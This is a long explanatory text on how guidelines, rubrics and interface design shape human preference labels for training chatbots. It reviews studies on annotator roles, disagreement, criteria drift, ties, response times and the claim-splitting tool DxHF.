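OpenAI's guide for InstructGPT gave more direction. It defined "helpful", "truthful" and "harmless" with examples and explained how to trade them off. In the version for final evaluations, truthfulness and harmlessness usually came first. Annotators could rank a response higher for its helpfulness only if it was much more helpful, only slightly less truthful or harmless, and not about a high-stakes matter such as medical advice. Under these rules, B wins. But when annotators were labelling the training data, OpenAI had told them to put helpfulness first, which favours A. The same pair could therefore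 get opposite labels at different stages of one project.

The HelpSteer3-Preference rules on searching the web and avoiding AI tools would lead the annotator to check A's medical claims. The annotator must then choose between the responses on a six-point scale, unless neither is valid. These rules leave the annotator better informed, but they don't settle whether a small overstatement outweighs a lot of useful detail.

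Commercial guidelines are meant to settle such questions in advance. Lambert describes them as intricate documents that cover corner cases and priorities and are agreed between the developer and the company supplying the annotators.

### Whose view should the annotator give?

An annotator who prefers A may know that the developer would prefer B. Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues (2021) argue in *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks* that developers should decide which of these views they want. Descriptive annotation asks people for their own beliefs, so that the data record how beliefs vary. A researcher studying opinions about hate speech needs this kind of data. Prescriptive annotation asks people to apply one belief spelled out in the guidelines, so that a model can learn to apply it consistently, which is what a social media company needs to enforce its content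 policy.

Röttger and colleagues tested the difference by randomly assigning 60 annotators to three groups of 20. All three groups labelled the same 200 Twitter posts as hateful or not.

| Instructions | Agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|
| Say whether you personally feel the post is hateful | 73.9% | 0.20 |
| Apply a short definition of hate speech | 72.5% | 0.15 |
| Apply detailed guidelines | 93.7% | 0.78 |

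Most posts got the same label, so annotators assigning labels at random in the same proportions would have agreed about 67% of the time. The short definition did not improve agreement. People who received it disagreed about mostly the same posts as people giving their personal views, which suggests they were giving their personal views too. A developer who defines "harmless" in one sentence may therefore get descriptive data while believing it is prescriptive.

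The 93.7% agreement shows that people can apply a detailed standard consistently to short posts, but not that the standard was good. Guidelines with a much narrower definition of hate speech might have produced equally high agreement on different labels. Röttger and colleagues see an advantage in writing the standard down, because outsiders can then read it and object, which they can't do if it exists only in annotators' heads.

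Written guidelines also make disagreement easier to act on. If the developer wants everyone to apply one standard, a split vote means that someone misapplied the guidelines or that the guidelines are unclear. In descriptive data, a split vote could reflect an error or a real difference of opinion. A developer who wants to represent a population's views may need dozens or hundreds of annotators per item. One study that Röttger and colleagues cite collected labels from 641 people, but for only 15 examples.

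*Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, by the philosopher Coyne (2026), divides the annotator's role more finely. Under the extension model, annotators stand in for designers who lack the time to judge every case themselves, so designers who disagree with a label have no reason to keep it. Under the evidence model, annotators know something the designers don't, either about the facts or what the public thinks, so the designers would be irrational to ignore them. Under the authority model, annotators, whom Coyne compares to a "mini-legislature", have a right to decide because they represent the public, even if no answer is correct.

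The table applies these roles to the tired user.

| Annotator's role | Whom to recruit | What to ask | What a split vote means |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extension | People who judge as the developer does | Which response best fits company policy? | Someone misapplied the policy |
| Evidence about facts | Doctors | Given what you know, are the medical claims true? | Someone is probably wrong |
| Evidence about public opinion | A representative sample | Would most people find this response frightening? | The public is divided, and the developer should record the split |
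| Authority | A random, representative group | Should the chatbot be able to answer like this? | The group has to settle a dispute, perhaps by majority vote |

Coyne accepts that a lone annotator has no authority over the company paying them. A representative group could acquire that authority if the company agreed to be bound by the result, much as governments set up independent agencies. Few developers have committed to this, so the model mostly describes what annotation could become.

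Problems arise when a developer mixes annotators' roles. Removing annotators who disagree with the company makes sense when their job is to extend the company's judgment, but it defeats the purpose of a survey of public opinion. Crediting "the public" with decisions that the company's researchers controlled is also misleading, because it seems to shift responsibility for the chatbot's behaviour onto people who had no power to determine it.

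Coyne classes InstructGPT as extension, because its researchers wrote that they were "aligning to our preferences" and answered annotators' questions about hard cases in a shared chat room. Coyne also argues that telling annotators to check whether outputs are "helpful, truthful, and harmless" leaves them unsure whose standard to use. This is a little unfair, because OpenAI's guide also defined all three words. But for borderline cases, OpenAI told annotators to consider which output they would rather receive from a customer assistant. Their answers would reflect their own preferences, although the project was meant to capture the researchers' preferences.

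Coyne proposes splitting a judgement into parts and giving each part to the right people. Doctors could check A's medical claims, a representative sample could judge whether A is frightening, and the company could decide whether its chatbot should discuss diagnoses at all.

### What people do when they know an AI will learn from them

Annotators may also answer differently because they know what their answers are for. Treiman, Ho and Kool (2023), in *Humans Forgo Reward to Instill Fairness into AI*, tested this with the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to split some money and the other accepts or rejects the offer. If the second player rejects it, neither gets anything. Participants responded to 24 offers to split $10, half of them supposedly from an AI and half from a person. The researchers told 110 participants that their choices would train an AI they would face in a later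 session. The other 103 heard nothing about training.

Participants who thought they were training an AI rejected more offers of $1 to $3 than those who didn't, but the two groups accepted offers of $4 to $6 about equally often. In a second experiment, people also rejected more low offers when only others would later face the AI, so they weren't just trying to get better offers for themselves. However, participants received only 5% of their winnings from one randomly chosen round, so rejecting a $3 offer could cost them at most 15 cents.

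*The consequences of AI training on human decision-making* (Treiman, Ho and Kool, 2024) found the same pattern across five experiments. When participants came back and learned that their choices would no longer train an AI, those who had trained one before still rejected unfair offers more often than those who had not, apparently out of habit.

People don't seem to calculate much when they train an AI. In *Do People Think Fast or Slow When Training AI?* (Treiman, Ho and Kool, 2025), participants trained an AI that would later respond to offers, including their own. They still rejected unfair offers, even though accepting low ones would have earned them more immediately and taught the AI to accept low offers from them later.

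Knowing about the training may not be enough to change people's choices. In *Opting In?* (Treiman, Ho and Kool, 2026), most participants agreed to let their choices train an AI, but most skipped the explanation of how this would work. Those who agreed without reading it behaved much like people who knew nothing about the training, while those who read it rejected unfair offers more often. Because participants chose whether to read, the readers may have cared more about fairness from the start.

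These experiments compared groups playing a bargaining game. They didn't test whether people judge chatbot responses differently for the same reason, though that seems likely in some cases. An annotator might enjoy a flattering reply but mark it down because they think a chatbot shouldn't flatter everyone. That label is misleading if the developer wants to know what users enjoy, but appropriate if the developer wants annotators to help decide how chatbots should behave. Guidelines can at least make clear whether annotators should pick the response they would like to receive or the one they think a chatbot should give.

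### When principles conflict or give no guidance

Even an annotator who knows whose view to give has to interpret the guidelines. Buyl, Khalaf and colleagues (2025), in *AI Alignment at Your Discretion*, call this freedom to interpret "discretion", by analogy with judges who apply general laws to particular cases. They measured it in two public datasets, PKU-SafeRLHF and the harmlessness part of Anthropic's dataset, with 21 principles such as "be helpful" and "reject cruelty". They used GPT-4o to compare each pair of responses on one principle at a time and record which response followed it better, or that neither did.

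The pairs fall into three kinds. If at least one principle favours a response and none favours the other, the principles agree and the annotator has no discretion. If two principles favour different responses, the annotator has to decide which matters more. If no principle favours either response, the annotator can choose freely, and the principles can't explain the choice. The principles conflicted in 15% to 20% of pairs.

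When the principles agreed on the better response, annotators still chose the other one 28.9% of the time in Anthropic's data and 14.4% in PKU-SafeRLHF. Buyl and colleagues go too far in calling these choices arbitrary, because the principles came from another project and neither dataset's annotators were using them. The principles also count as agreeing when one supports a response and the other 20 support neither, so the annotator may have had a good reason that wasn't on the list. Ordinary mistakes could account for much of the rest, since the simple calculation from Anthropic's 63% agreement rate implied that annotators were wrong about a quarter of the time.

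GPT-4o may have made mistakes too. In Anthropic's data, its overall choices went against the agreed principles less than 1% of the time, but only because it had judged the principles itself. Claude 3.5 Sonnet went against them 9.3% of the time and DeepSeek-V3 15.6%.

Annotators' choices in these conflicts show which principles they prioritised. For each pair of principles, Buyl and colleagues counted how often people sided with each one, then used a formula like Bradley–Terry to give every principle a weight. In Anthropic's data, rejecting conspiracy theories, racism and cruelty ranked highest, while being helpful, being obedient and protecting free speech ranked lowest, though no principle won every time. Nobody had written this order of priorities down, although the low rank of helpfulness is unsurprising in data about avoiding harm.

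Longer guidelines don't necessarily leave annotators less discretion. Adding a principle gives guidance on some previously uncovered pairs of responses, but it also creates new conflicts with existing principles. Making a principle more specific removes some conflicts, but the principle applies to fewer pairs. A developer can reduce conflicts by ranking the principles, as OpenAI did for InstructGPT, but its annotators still had to decide what counted as "slightly" less truthful.

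Priorities can also get lost after annotation. Buyl and colleagues trained two reward models on Anthropic's data, and both ranked the principles much as the annotators had, ordering 14% and 21% of pairs of principles differently. Two chatbots trained with those reward models ordered 71% and 44% of pairs differently from the annotators. This is weak evidence that training fails to pass priorities on, because the researchers asked the chatbots to judge responses, not write them. One chatbot went against the agreed principles two-thirds of the time, which is worse than chance and suggests that it couldn't do the judging task.

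Unlike annotators, judges have to give reasons, which a higher court can review. *Let Guidelines Guide You* (2024) points out that annotators usually don't record which guideline they applied, and proposes that they should. For the tired user, one annotator might cite the rule on medical advice and another the rule on helpfulness, which would show the developer that the guidelines needed a clearer order of priorities. People are often wrong about their reasons, so a cited rule may not be what drove the choice, but it does show how annotators think the rules apply.

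### Criteria that change while people use them

To write good guidelines, a developer has to anticipate what annotators will see. Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues (2024), in *Who Validates the Validators?*, found that people have trouble doing this even for their own tasks. They built EvalGen, a tool that helps developers create automatic checks for AI outputs. A language model suggests criteria, which the developer can edit, and then writes several versions of a check for each one. Meanwhile, the developer marks a sample of outputs as good or bad, and EvalGen keeps the versions that best match these marks.

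Nine professionals tried the tool on a task adapted from a real product. They needed criteria to grade the outputs, but their criteria changed as they graded, and some went back and changed earlier grades. Even those who started by grading kept refining their criteria as they graded more. The researchers call this "criteria drift" and conclude that nobody can fully determine the criteria before people have judged some outputs.

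Drift can be a kind of learning. An annotator judging answers to the tired user might start with the rule that medical claims must be correct. After reading a response that correctly lists a brain tumour as a possible cause, the annotator might add that a response should say how likely each cause is. The annotator probably cared about this all along but hadn't thought to write it down. Drift can also be overfitting, which means learning something that is true only of the examples at hand. If the three best responses all use bullet points, the annotator might start to require bullet points, even though a good response could also be a paragraph.

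In *Designing Staged Evaluation Workflows for LLMs*, Szymanski, Gebreegziabher and colleagues (2026) found signs of both. They recruited five dietitians, five mathematics teachers and ten people who had used such services. For each of three prompts in their area, participants spent about 10 minutes writing criteria and then about 15 minutes revising them after seeing three AI responses. Five language models did the same task.

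The experts wrote much of their knowledge into their criteria before seeing any response. One dietitian wrote that a recommended cereal should have less than 20% of the daily value for added sugar and at least 10% for fibre and for protein. Lay people focused more on layout, plain language and cost. The models' criteria mostly restated the prompt in general terms, such as "clear, actionable dietary advice".

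After seeing the responses, experts added criteria in reaction to errors and lay people added criteria in reaction to omissions, while the models did neither. A rule against an error is likely to be useful again, since other responses can contain the same error. But all three groups based their new criteria on features of the responses they saw, so their criteria became more alike. Some of this agreement may therefore be due to which responses they were shown. Szymanski and colleagues warn that criteria written only by models could build the flaws of those responses into the standard.

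Their study can't show how much of the drift was learning, because nobody tested the revised criteria on new responses. A developer could do this by having people choose between new responses from other models. If the revised criteria predict those choices better than the original criteria do, the person has learned something that applies beyond the responses they first judged.

In *EvalAssist*, Ashktorab, Johnson and colleagues (2025) watched 15 professionals refine criteria for an AI judge. The professionals made some criteria more specific and others more general, and sometimes changed their own verdicts instead. The researchers recommend showing people varied contexts so that their criteria don't become too narrow.

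Developers can let the criteria drift during a trial run and then freeze them. In *EverydayBench*, Huang, Wang and colleagues (2026) did this for a test of AI agents on 77 everyday tasks, such as finding a studio to rent. At least three people wrote the criteria for each task, tried them on good and bad pilot results, and revised them until the criteria accepted valid alternatives and penalised known failures. In preference labelling, the developer would also have to redo or discard labels collected before the last revision, because they follow an older standard. Lambert reports that the first weeks of a data contract are partly for calibration, and that developers expect to discard more of the early data.

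### Rubrics for a single prompt

General guidelines have to cover every prompt, whereas a rubric can list what a good answer to one prompt needs. Tasks in EverydayBench average 7.6 criteria each. Software checks arithmetic and file formats, and an AI model checks whether cited web pages support the agent's claims. Qualities that need judgement, such as whether a recommendation makes the trade-offs clear, get a score from 1 to 5, with written descriptions of what earns a 1, a 3 and a 5.

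People still disagreed about those qualities. Two annotators who independently scored 72 parts of the agents' work had a kappa of 0.642. When two annotators judged whether web pages supported particular claims, kappa was 0.810. Several people had defined what each score meant for each task, but annotators had to use discretion when applying the definitions.

Developers can also train models on rubric scores. Weng, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training*, had GPT-5 write a weighted rubric for each prompt before the chatbot produced any responses. A second model judged whether a response met each criterion fully (1), partly (0.5) or not at all (0). The rubric score is the weighted average:

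rubric score = (w₁v₁ + w₂v₂ + … + wₘvₘ) / (w₁ + w₂ + … + wₘ)

Here m is the number of criteria, w is a criterion's weight and v is the response's mark on it. Suppose the rubric for the tired user gives a weight of 3 to naming common causes, 3 to saying when to see a doctor, and 2 to not overstating what symptoms reveal. If response A got marks of 1, 0.5 and 0, its score would be (3 + 1.5 + 0)/8, or about 0.56.

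In addition to the rubric score, Weng and colleagues had the judge give each response an overall score from 0 to 10, because a response can meet every criterion and still be incoherent or poorly balanced. If A got 7 overall and both scores had equal weight, its reward would be the average of its rubric score, 0.56, and 0.70, or 0.63. For exact requirements, such as a word limit, they also used a program to check the response and included the result in the reward.

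They trained four models on 13,000 prompts without any human preference labels. Average scores on five tests of writing and following instructions rose by 4.7 to 8.7 points. The smaller of two Qwen3 models, for example, went from 51.4 to 60.1. The gains came from the whole method, so the rubrics account for only part of them. AI models also grade the writing tests, so those results show improvement by AI judges' standards, not necessarily by people's.

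Rubric-based rewards can compete with reward models trained on preference data. On RewardBench 2, which tests how well a system picks out the better response, the best version of the rubric-based method scored 85.1 and a strong trained reward model scored 84.1. But in the category for recognising good, relevant answers to ordinary questions, the trained model led 98.4 to 82.7. It may have learned to recognise qualities that nobody had listed in a rubric.

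Since GPT-5 wrote all the rubrics, these results can't show whether people would have written better ones. Szymanski and colleagues found that experts wrote more specific criteria than models did, but those models dated from 2024 or earlier and had minimal instructions. Other projects combine human preferences with model-written rubrics. Lv and colleagues, for example, used their human comparisons of research reports to train a model that writes rubrics. These rubrics can predict people's choices and still be wrong about their reasons, as can any criteria that researchers infer from past choices.

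### What a tighter rule costs

Strict rules raise agreement, but the labels may become less accurate. Suppose annotators using their own judgement pick the response the developer would want 75.5% of the time, which gives the familiar 63% agreement if their mistakes are independent. The developer then gives them a simple rule, such as choosing the response that names more possible causes. Annotators apply it correctly 95% of the time, so agreement rises to about 90%. But if the rule picks the wanted response in only 75% of pairs, a single label is right about 73% of the time, down from 75.5%.

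The difference grows as the developer collects more labels. With eleven independent judgements per pair, the majority is right about 97% of the time without the rule, compared with about 75% with it. Adding more people doesn't raise the 75%, because everyone who applies the rule makes the same mistakes. A developer who looked only at the agreement rate would think the rule had greatly improved the data.

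Written rules can prevent mistakes that annotators share. For example, fake links misled Anthropic's crowdworkers, who would have caught them if they had been told to open every link. Rules are therefore most useful where the developer knows what annotators overlook and can tell them how to check it, as with facts, sources and arithmetic.

Rules about tone, or about whether an answer suits the person asking, often have to use something easier to observe in place of the quality itself. "Mentions that tiredness is common" is easier to check than "reassures the user without dismissing them", but a cold response can pass the first test. The professionals who used EvalAssist preferred to score outputs against criteria when they wanted clarity and control, and to compare two outputs when the criteria were subtle or subjective.

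To find out what a rule is replacing, a developer can have one group of annotators choose freely between the two responses in each pair and another group apply the rule to the same pairs. The developer can then show the first group the pairs on which the two groups disagreed. If annotators in the first group understand why the rule favors one response and still prefer the other, the rule has probably left out something they care about.

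## Can a better interface produce better comparisons?

Even with clear guidelines, an annotator has to read two long texts and keep track of how they differ. A better screen layout can make this easier, and better answer options can capture more of what the annotator thinks. There is some evidence that such changes help, but most of it comes from small studies. Some changes also affect people's judgements as well as how they report them.

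### What the standard form demands

The usual form shows a conversation, two responses side by side and a way to pick one. In *DxHF*, Shi, Cheng and colleagues (2025) divide the annotator's task into five steps: understand the conversation, read both responses, find the parts that correspond, judge each difference and combine these judgements into one choice. The form helps only by placing the texts next to each other, and the rest depends on the annotator's attention and memory. A warning in the second paragraph of one response may correspond to one in the last paragraph of the other, and many annotators never read that far.

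Some developers use interfaces other than a choice between two responses. InstructGPT's annotators, for example, ranked up to nine responses at once. A ranking of nine gives 36 pairs (9 × 8 / 2), but these aren't independent judgements, because misreading one response can affect all eight of its pairs. OpenAI processed all the pairs from a prompt together in training, which reduced overfitting. *Building Intelligent User Interfaces for Human-AI Alignment* (Shi, 2026) compares six interfaces and complains that researchers treat the interface as an implementation detail.

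ChatGPT also sometimes shows ordinary users two responses and asks which they prefer. *Users as Annotators* (2025) points out that this can produce a huge amount of data, but without quality control. A user who wants to get on with a task may click on either response. The paper proposes estimating how attentive each user is and filtering the data accordingly.

### What the answer options leave out

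An interface that makes people pick a winner hides how often they wouldn't otherwise pick one. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (2026) analyses votes in which people comparing two AI answers could also call a tie or say that both were bad. They called a tie 18.7% of the time and said both were bad 17.0% of the time. A forced choice would have recorded these votes, more than a third of the total, as preferences for one answer.

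| Option | What it adds | What happens if the label must name a winner |
|---|---|---|
| Tie | The annotator has no preference between the responses | An arbitrary choice looks like a preference |
| "Both are bad" | Neither response is good enough | The less bad response counts as a good example |
| Slight or strong preference | How much better the winner is | A narrow win counts as much as a clear one |
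| "Cannot judge" | The annotator lacks the knowledge or information to choose | A guess looks like a judgement |

A tie can mean several things. *Drawing Conclusions from Draws* (2025) used GPT-4.1 to rate the difficulty and subjectivity of the prompts in 3,000 LMArena votes. Ties were 37% more likely on the easiest prompts and 35% more likely on the least subjective ones, probably because both chatbots had given the right answer. Such a tie shows that the prompt was too easy to separate the chatbots, not that they are equally good in general.

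Developers don't have to discard ties, because statisticians extended the Bradley–Terry formula to include them decades ago. In one version, from 1967, a number θ of at least 1 represents how readily people call a tie:

P(A wins) = exp(r_A) / (exp(r_A) + θ × exp(r_B))

The formula for the chance that B wins is the same with A and B swapped, and the remaining probability goes to a tie. If θ is 2 and the scores are equal, A wins, B wins and a tie each have a probability of one third. If A is 1 point ahead, A wins 58% of the time, B wins 15% and they tie 27%. If θ is 1, there are no ties and the formula reduces to the ordinary one.

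*Reward Learning From Preference With Ties* (2024) reported benefits from extending reward learning to account for ties, but had no real human dataset with ties to test this on. *TODO* (2024) reported that its own method for handling ties consistently beat a standard method that trains a chatbot directly on winners and losers.

Developers usually discard "cannot judge" answers. *PrivacyAlign*, for instance, reviewed every item an annotator had marked "unsure" and then dropped it. This keeps guesses out of the data, but the remaining pairs are easier than those the chatbot will face. A developer could instead send the dropped pairs to someone with more expertise or context.

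### Strength and response time

If we know how strong preferences are, we can infer comparisons that nobody made. If an annotator strongly prefers A to C but only slightly prefers A to B, then B is probably better than C. *ResponseRank* (Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues, 2025) uses this idea to train reward models. It ranks comparisons by strength of preference, then trains the model to score the two options further apart when the preference is stronger.

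Asking about strength takes extra effort, so some researchers have tried to infer it from how long people take to choose. Sawarni, Sarmasarkar and Syrgkanis (2025), in *Preference Learning with Response Time*, use a model from psychology in which a person gathers noisy evidence until it favours one option by a fixed amount. If one option is much better, the evidence builds quickly. If the options are close, it wanders back and forth for longer. Let d be the difference in value between the options and a the amount of evidence the person requires. Then:

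P(choosing the better option) = 1 / (1 + exp(−2ad))

average decision time = a × tanh(ad) / d

The function tanh rises from 0 towards 1 as its input grows, and the average time is a² when d is 0. The first equation is the Bradley–Terry formula with a different scale. With a set to 1, the two equations give:

| Difference in value | Chance of choosing the better option | Average decision time |
|---|---|---|
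| 0 | 50% | 1.00 |
| 1 | 88% | 0.76 |
| 2 | 98.2% | 0.48 |
| 3 | 99.8% | 0.33 |

People nearly always pick the better option whether the difference in value is 2 or 3, so their choices barely distinguish the two. But their decision time is almost a third shorter when the difference is 3. Sawarni and colleagues prove that, for simple reward models, error grows exponentially with the strength of the preferences when the model learns from choices alone, and much more slowly when it also uses decision time. Their method also beat choice-only training in experiments on synthetic and partly synthetic data, including one on preferences between images.

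Response times are harder to interpret for text because annotators spend most of the time reading. At 250 words a minute, two 300-word responses take almost two and a half minutes to read and two 50-word responses take 24 seconds, whatever the reader prefers. People also read at different speeds. Kaufmann and colleagues therefore compare times only within similar groups, such as one annotator's answers. With simulated response times, their method matched standard training with 61% to 83% as much data.

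On MultiPref, which has four annotators per pair, models that used real response times performed poorly, perhaps because annotators also had to rate several qualities and justify their choices. Using annotators' own statements that a preference was slight or clear raised scores on RewardBench 2 by 0.6 percentage points, which could easily be chance. Using agreement among the four annotators as the measure of strength raised scores by 3.0 points. However, this requires several people per pair, and it treats a pair that divides people with strong opposing tastes as one that nobody feels strongly about.

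A fast answer can also be careless. Shi and colleagues excluded participants who took less than 10 seconds per answer, and *PrivacyAlign* removed clearly rushed work. The same quick answer could count as a sign of strong preference in one project and as grounds for exclusion in another. Developers who want to use response time to measure preference strength therefore need other evidence that the annotator read the responses.

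### Splitting responses into claims

Shi and colleagues built DxHF, an interface that does some of the matching for the annotator. GPT-4 splits each response into claims, short sentences that each contain one piece of information. For example, a sentence about an actor who has also written and directed two short films and is developing a feature becomes four claims. Another model scores how relevant each claim is to the conversation, and the interface shows less relevant claims in paler grey. It also links similar claims in the two responses and labels each link with a keyword. Annotators can still read the original text and choose whether to open the list of claims.

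In the example of the person who had been tired for weeks, DxHF might link the advice about seeing a doctor in the two responses. Claims about particular illnesses would appear only on the longer response's side, so the annotator could see at once what that response added.

The main test involved 160 people recruited through Prolific. Each made five comparisons with DxHF and five with an ordinary side-by-side form, choosing the more helpful response and rating their certainty from 1 to 5. The order of the two interfaces varied. The ten pairs came from Anthropic's public dataset, and an answer counted as accurate if it matched the dataset's label.

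| | Ordinary form | DxHF |
|---|---|---|
| Answers that matched the label | 61.6% | 66.3% |
| Average extra time per comparison | — | 18 seconds |

The improvement of 4.7 percentage points was statistically significant (p = 0.03). When the researchers excluded participants who had rated their certainty as 5, the improvement among the remaining 138 was 6.4 points. This fits the researchers' expectation that splitting up a task helps most when people are unsure. But participants rated their certainty after using each interface, and some said DxHF had made them more confident, so the interface may have influenced who counted as unsure.

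Matching these labels is a rough measure of accuracy, since Anthropic's researchers and crowdworkers agreed only about 63% of the time. Shi and colleagues say that DxHF brings people closer to the consensus, but each label generally records one crowdworker's choice. If the labels contain random errors, the study may understate DxHF's benefit, because a better judge would disagree with the wrong labels.

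With only ten pairs, though, one wrong label could also create the apparent benefit. Suppose DxHF moved people 25 percentage points towards the labelled response on one pair. If that label was wrong, correcting it would turn the average gain of 4.7 points into a loss of 0.3.

The researchers had also chosen the pairs to suit a general audience, removing short responses, pairs whose lengths differed by more than 30 words, and questions that required specialist knowledge. The study therefore provides little evidence about whether DxHF would help annotators avoid favoring a response just because it is much longer, or judge one on an unfamiliar subject.

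A smaller study of 36 people tested which features mattered. Participants matched the labels 66.7% of the time with the full interface, 65.7% without the links and 63.0% without the shading for relevance. Each person made three comparisons with each version, or 108 per version, so these gaps from the full interface are only about one answer and four answers. Participants also rated the full version most useful, at 4.31 out of 5, compared with 3.94 without links and 3.81 without shading.

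An extra 18 seconds per comparison adds 50 hours of work over 10,000 comparisons. That may be worthwhile for long factual answers, and several participants said they would use DxHF for complex questions and the ordinary form for simple ones. Shi and colleagues exclude judgements of tone, style and coherence from DxHF's scope because these depend on the whole text. A list of claims might show that both responses tell the tired user to see a doctor, but not that one is kind and the other cold.

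DxHF could also introduce errors. If the relevance model greys out an important safety warning, it does so for every annotator, so their mistakes won't cancel out. Shi and colleagues kept the original text available partly for this reason. One participant warned that the analysis could mislead anyone who didn't also read the full text.

### When a helpful tool doesn't help

An earlier experiment at Google shows why developers should test such tools and not rely on annotators' opinions of them. For *A Pilot Study on Annotation Interfaces for Summary Comparisons*, Gooding, Werner and Cărbune (2023) interviewed six trained annotators who had spent six months picking the best of five summaries. They asked about problems with the form and designed a new one, in which clicking a word highlighted it everywhere in the article and the summaries.

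Agreement fell from an average kappa of 0.59 with the old form to 0.46 with the new one, although it recovered to 0.52 over the last 100 items. The highlighting may not have caused the drop, because the task had changed too. Annotators now ranked as many of the best summaries as they liked, which was more demanding, and they had no experience with the new form.

All six annotators said highlighting was useful, but one never used it. Gooding and colleagues suspect that people who depended on the company for work felt pressure to praise its new tool. DxHF's participants had less reason to please anyone, but their favourable comments are still weaker evidence than their answers.

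The new form did record how often annotators changed their top choice before submitting it. These changes were significantly related to how much annotators agreed with each other, so a developer could use them to find difficult items without asking extra questions.

Some interfaces go further than highlighting and show annotators an AI model's assessment. This may reveal errors they missed, but it may also lead them to accept the model's mistakes. In the *PrivacyAlign* interface, annotators commit to an answer before they see the AI's analysis, and can then revise it. Wu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Large Language Models with Searcher Preferences*, use two groups. One scores responses without help, while the other sees the AI judge's reasoning and the evidence it cites. Senior experts settle the cases where the groups' scores differ. Both methods preserve some judgements that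 the AI hasn't influenced, so the developer can see what its help changes.

### Hearing the same words

People may also prefer a different response if they hear the responses instead of reading them. Broukhim, Weibel and Jolly (2026), in *Same Words, Different Judgments*, took 100 prompts from PRISM, each with two chatbot responses, and had software read the responses aloud. One group read the responses and another listened to them. About nine people in each group rated each response from 1 to 100. Both groups got the two responses one after the other.

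The same response scored higher on average in both formats for only 53 of the 100 prompts, about what chance would produce. Some of this disagreement must be noise, since two groups of readers would also differ on close pairs, and the study had no second group of readers for comparison. But a statistical test that allowed for differences between participants found that the format did change preferences on particular prompts. The change of format didn't consistently favour one kind of response. The winner changed for 68% of the prompts that made sense only with the earlier conversation, compared with 35% of the others.

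A response's length affected ratings less in audio than in text, perhaps because listeners can't skim or see which response is longer. In their comments, listeners mentioned the user and help more often, while readers mentioned detail more often. Both groups gave slightly higher scores to whichever response came second.

The study also shows how turning scores into choices can distort people's preferences. When participants named a winner, the median gap between their scores for the two responses was 34 points for readers and 20 for listeners. A developer who counted any pair less than 30 points apart as a tie would keep most of the readers' preferences but discard most of the listeners', even though both groups had said which response they preferred. The difference between readers and listeners was smaller with a more expressive voice but didn't disappear.

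Broukhim and colleagues recommend keeping the original scores, partly because they say developers can't correct a binary choice for order effects afterwards. That claim is too strong, since a developer who recorded the order can estimate its average effect across many choices. But keeping the scores does let developers set a different threshold for each format.

### Changing how people judge to suit the algorithm

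The interfaces discussed so far try to help people judge in their own way, but Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025), in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, tried to get people to judge the way the learning algorithm assumes they do. People's judgments depart from that assumption mainly when they compare parts of a longer task, such as short stretches of a robot's route, because a stretch can be good in more than one sense.

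Most algorithms assume that people prefer the stretch with the higher partial return, which is the sum of the rewards earned within it. Another possibility is that people prefer the one with less regret, which is how far its moves fall short of the best possible ones. If every move has a certain outcome:

regret = V(start) − (partial return + V(end))

V is the most reward a vehicle could still earn from a given position. Suppose the vehicle loses 1 point per move, gains 1 per coin, and gains 50 for reaching the goal. Each coin can be collected only once. The vehicle starts five moves from the goal with no coins on the way, so V(start) is 50 − 5, or 45. On path A, it moves three steps away from the goal and picks up two coins, while on path B it moves three steps towards the goal.

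| | Path A | Path B |
|---|---|---|
| Partial return | −3 + 2 = −1 | −3 |
| Moves left to the goal | 8 | 2 |
| V(end) | 50 − 8 = 42 | 50 − 2 = 48 |
| Regret | 45 − (−1 + 42) = 4 | 45 − (−3 + 48) = 0 |

Path A has the higher partial return and path B has the lower regret. The Bradley–Terry formula predicts that people pick A 88% of the time if they judge by partial return, and B 98% of the time if they judge by regret. An algorithm that assumes partial return but learns from people who judge by regret might wrongly infer from their repeated choice of B that coins are bad.

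Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues taught people a similar delivery game, including what everything in it was worth, and then asked them to compare short paths. They tried three ways of influencing the comparisons. The first showed each path's partial return or regret on the screen, which is impossible in practice because the developer wouldn't know the rewards. The second trained people to work out one of these quantities and choose by it. The third changed only the question. The control group was asked "Which path do you prefer?", while the other groups were asked either "Which path has better immediate outcomes?", to encourage choosing by partial return, or "Which path reflects better decision-making?", to encourage choosing by regret.

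| Method | People per group | Shift towards partial return | Shift towards regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Showing the quantity | 39 to 43 | Significant | Significant |
| Training, same game | 10 | Significant | Significant |
| Training, then a different game | 10 | Significant | None |
| Rewording the question | 9 | Small but significant | Not significant |

In the different game, people trained on the delivery task judged a spaceship's routes with new rewards. Those who had learned to add up rewards continued to do so, but training in regret made no detectable difference. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues suspect that calculating regret and then learning a second game was exhausting, and people in that group did report more trouble concentrating. The control group's choices were already fairly close to the regret model, which also left less room for improvement.

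Rewording the question had an unexpected effect when the researchers added tunnels that moved the vehicle to a random place. They asked one group "Which path do you prefer to start with?", hoping that people would consider where the vehicle ended up. The question instead shifted their choices significantly towards regret, a measure of how good a decision was regardless of how luck affected the outcome.

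Closer conformity usually helped the algorithm learn rewards that led to good play. But when people were trained to use partial return, the algorithm learned poorly from their choices even though they followed it closely. The researchers attribute this to a known difficulty in recovering rewards from partial returns.

The practical experiments were small, and many people failed the checks on understanding and attention. The researchers removed 33 of 60 participants from the rewording experiment and 19 of 49 from the training experiment. In the training experiment, they removed nine of 19 people from each of the control and partial-return groups but only one of 11 from the regret group. Training in regret may therefore have helped people understand the game, although the researchers argue, based on further analysis, that better knowledge of the rewards doesn't explain their results.

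### Is this measurement or persuasion?

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues say they try to change only how people turn their values into choices, not the values themselves. This is convincing for the delivery game. Someone who picks path A when judging immediate outcomes and path B when judging decision-making hasn't changed how much they value coins. They have answered two different questions correctly, and the algorithm learns more if it accounts for which one they answered.

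But the participants had learned the value of everything in the game from the researchers, so the experiments couldn't show whether the same training would change values people already hold. When annotators have no settled preference between two chatbot responses, the question itself may shape their answer, and Ghafouri and colleagues warn that reward models may learn the question's framing. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues themselves conclude that feedback reflects the interface as well as the person's underlying preferences.

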